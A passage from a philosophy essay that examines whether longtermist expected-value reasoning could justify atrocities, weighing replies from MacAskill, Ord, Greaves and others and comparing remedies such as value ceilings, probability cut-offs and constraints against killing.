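Peter Singer, a utilitarian who thinks that preventing extinction is important, raised a historical version of the worry in "The Hinge of History" (2021). He recalled that the promise of communism gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis justified theirs by the goal of a thousand-year Reich. Singer did not accuse any longtermist of wanting atrocities, but he added that Marx had never imagined what a regime would do in his name.

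Longtermists usually reply that violence in the name of a distant goal has a terrible record. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill says that when someone calculates that a harmful act will have good consequences, the calculation is almost never correct in practice. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord warns that one person who acts without integrity could damage the whole effort to protect humanity's future. The appeal to the record is weak if violent utopians usually achieved nothing, because a fanatic could answer that she needs only a tiny chance of success. It is stronger if violence more often moved its users further from their goals, because the expected value of violence is then negative, and higher stakes make it more negative. Singer's two examples support the second reading, since both regimes collapsed and neither brought about the future it had promised. But a maximiser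 could still claim that her case was different, and the record would be only one piece of evidence against her.

Longtermists also appeal to moral uncertainty. MacAskill thinks we should give weight to several moral theories, including ones that forbid harming people for the greater good. Whether this protects people depends on how we combine the theories. Suppose the president is 99.9 per cent sure that people have rights, and counts each killing as a million times as bad as an ordinary death. Killing 80 million people is then as bad as 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> deaths. But if she multiplies the remaining 0.1 per cent by a one-in-a-million chance of saving 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> future lives, the result is 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives, so she acts on the theory she barely believes. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, quite generally, if we handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, giving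 any credence at all to a reckless theory makes us act recklessly.

The president could instead decide by a vote among moral theories, giving more votes to those she finds more plausible. Theories that recognise rights would then easily win. But if she were 60 per cent confident in maximising, the vote might go the other way, so the Germans would be safe only if she already had the right moral views.

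The third reply is that longtermists can respect rights. MacAskill says it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when doing so would bring about the best outcome. "The Case for Strong Longtermism", which he wrote with Hilary Greaves, argues that high stakes can create a duty to help the far future, but limits the argument to cases where helping would not seriously violate anyone's rights. The argument therefore applies to giving money or choosing a career, but does not support bombing Germany. Greaves and MacAskill also count worries about fanaticism among the strongest objections to their view, according to an online summary of Wilkinson's paper. This is the best of the three replies, because it would hold even if the violence were likely to succeed. But it requires rejecting premise (3), so a longtermist who is a strict maximiser cannot use it.

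### What each remedy does for the victims

Philosophers have proposed several ways to stop tiny chances of enormous value from determining what we should do. The next table compares three of them, assuming that the possible gain is 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> lives and that killing people is the only way to get a chance of it. The ceiling of 10<sup>15</sup> means that no future gain can be worth more than 10<sup>15</sup> present lives.

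| Remedy | Killings that a one-in-a-trillion chance could outweigh | Killings that a one-in-a-million chance could outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| A ceiling of 10<sup>15</sup> on value | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Ignoring chances below one in a billion | None | 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| A constraint on killing | None | None |

A ceiling raises the probability of success needed to justify a sacrifice, but it doesn't forbid sacrifice. If we lowered this one to 10<sup>12</sup>, a one-in-a-trillion chance could outweigh at most one death, but a one-in-a-million chance could still outweigh a million. A ceiling low enough to rule out sacrifice at every probability would mean that humanity's whole future mattered less than one person now alive.

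A ceiling on everyone's welfare, like the Saturation View's, can make killing count as less bad. A reader of Forethought's post on that view objects that in an infinite world every type of experience might already have reached its limit, so murder would make no difference to how good the world is. Beckstead and Thomas raise a related problem for bounded value in general. If we are near the limit, how much good we can do here depends on how well things have gone in remote galaxies, so the authorities might have to know about aliens to judge how bad it would be to kill a settler.

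Ignoring chances below a cut-off would fully protect people from a one-in-a-trillion scheme, but it would give the Germans no protection because the chance in their case is above the cut-off. The cut-off is also easy to get around. A government might plan 10,000 massacres, each with an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of securing the great future. Each chance is below the cut-off, but together they come to about one in 100 million, which is above it. The government could therefore approve the whole programme after rejecting every massacre in it.

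The simplest version of this remedy also fails because, if we describe outcomes precisely enough, every one of them has a tiny probability, and we would have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair it by setting aside only the extremely good and extremely bad ends of the range, except to break ties, but their version still has the drawbacks of a timid theory. The remedy also would not necessarily reduce the influence of the far future. According to an online summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism survives even if we discount small probabilities.

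A constraint on killing protects people at every probability of a cosmic gain, but only if it has no threshold above which the stakes override it. The size of the possible gain then doesn't affect whether killing is permitted. The constraint must also be limited to deaths that we intend or can foresee for particular people, or it would forbid driving to the shops. The killings in the cull and in Häggström's case fall well within that limit.

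However, a constraint against killing does not protect people from neglect. Wilkinson's donor kills nobody when she funds the positronium research, but somebody dies of malaria as a result. A government could spend its whole health budget in the same way without violating the constraint.

An objection to this needs a claim about whom we should help. In "Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People" (2025), Emma Curran considers theories that compare people's complaints one by one instead of adding them together. The malaria patient can complain that the donor let her die when she could certainly have been saved. Each person in the far future can complain at most about losing a tiny chance of a benefit, and many of them would never have existed anyway. On such a theory, the donor should buy the bednets.

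This protects the patient, but it can also require us to let many more people die. Suppose we can either save one person for certain or reduce everyone's risk of death by one in a million. The second option would save about 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today, but each of the eight billion has only a tiny complaint if we save the one person instead. If the strength of a complaint depends on each person's chances, the theory implies that we should let the 8,000 die.
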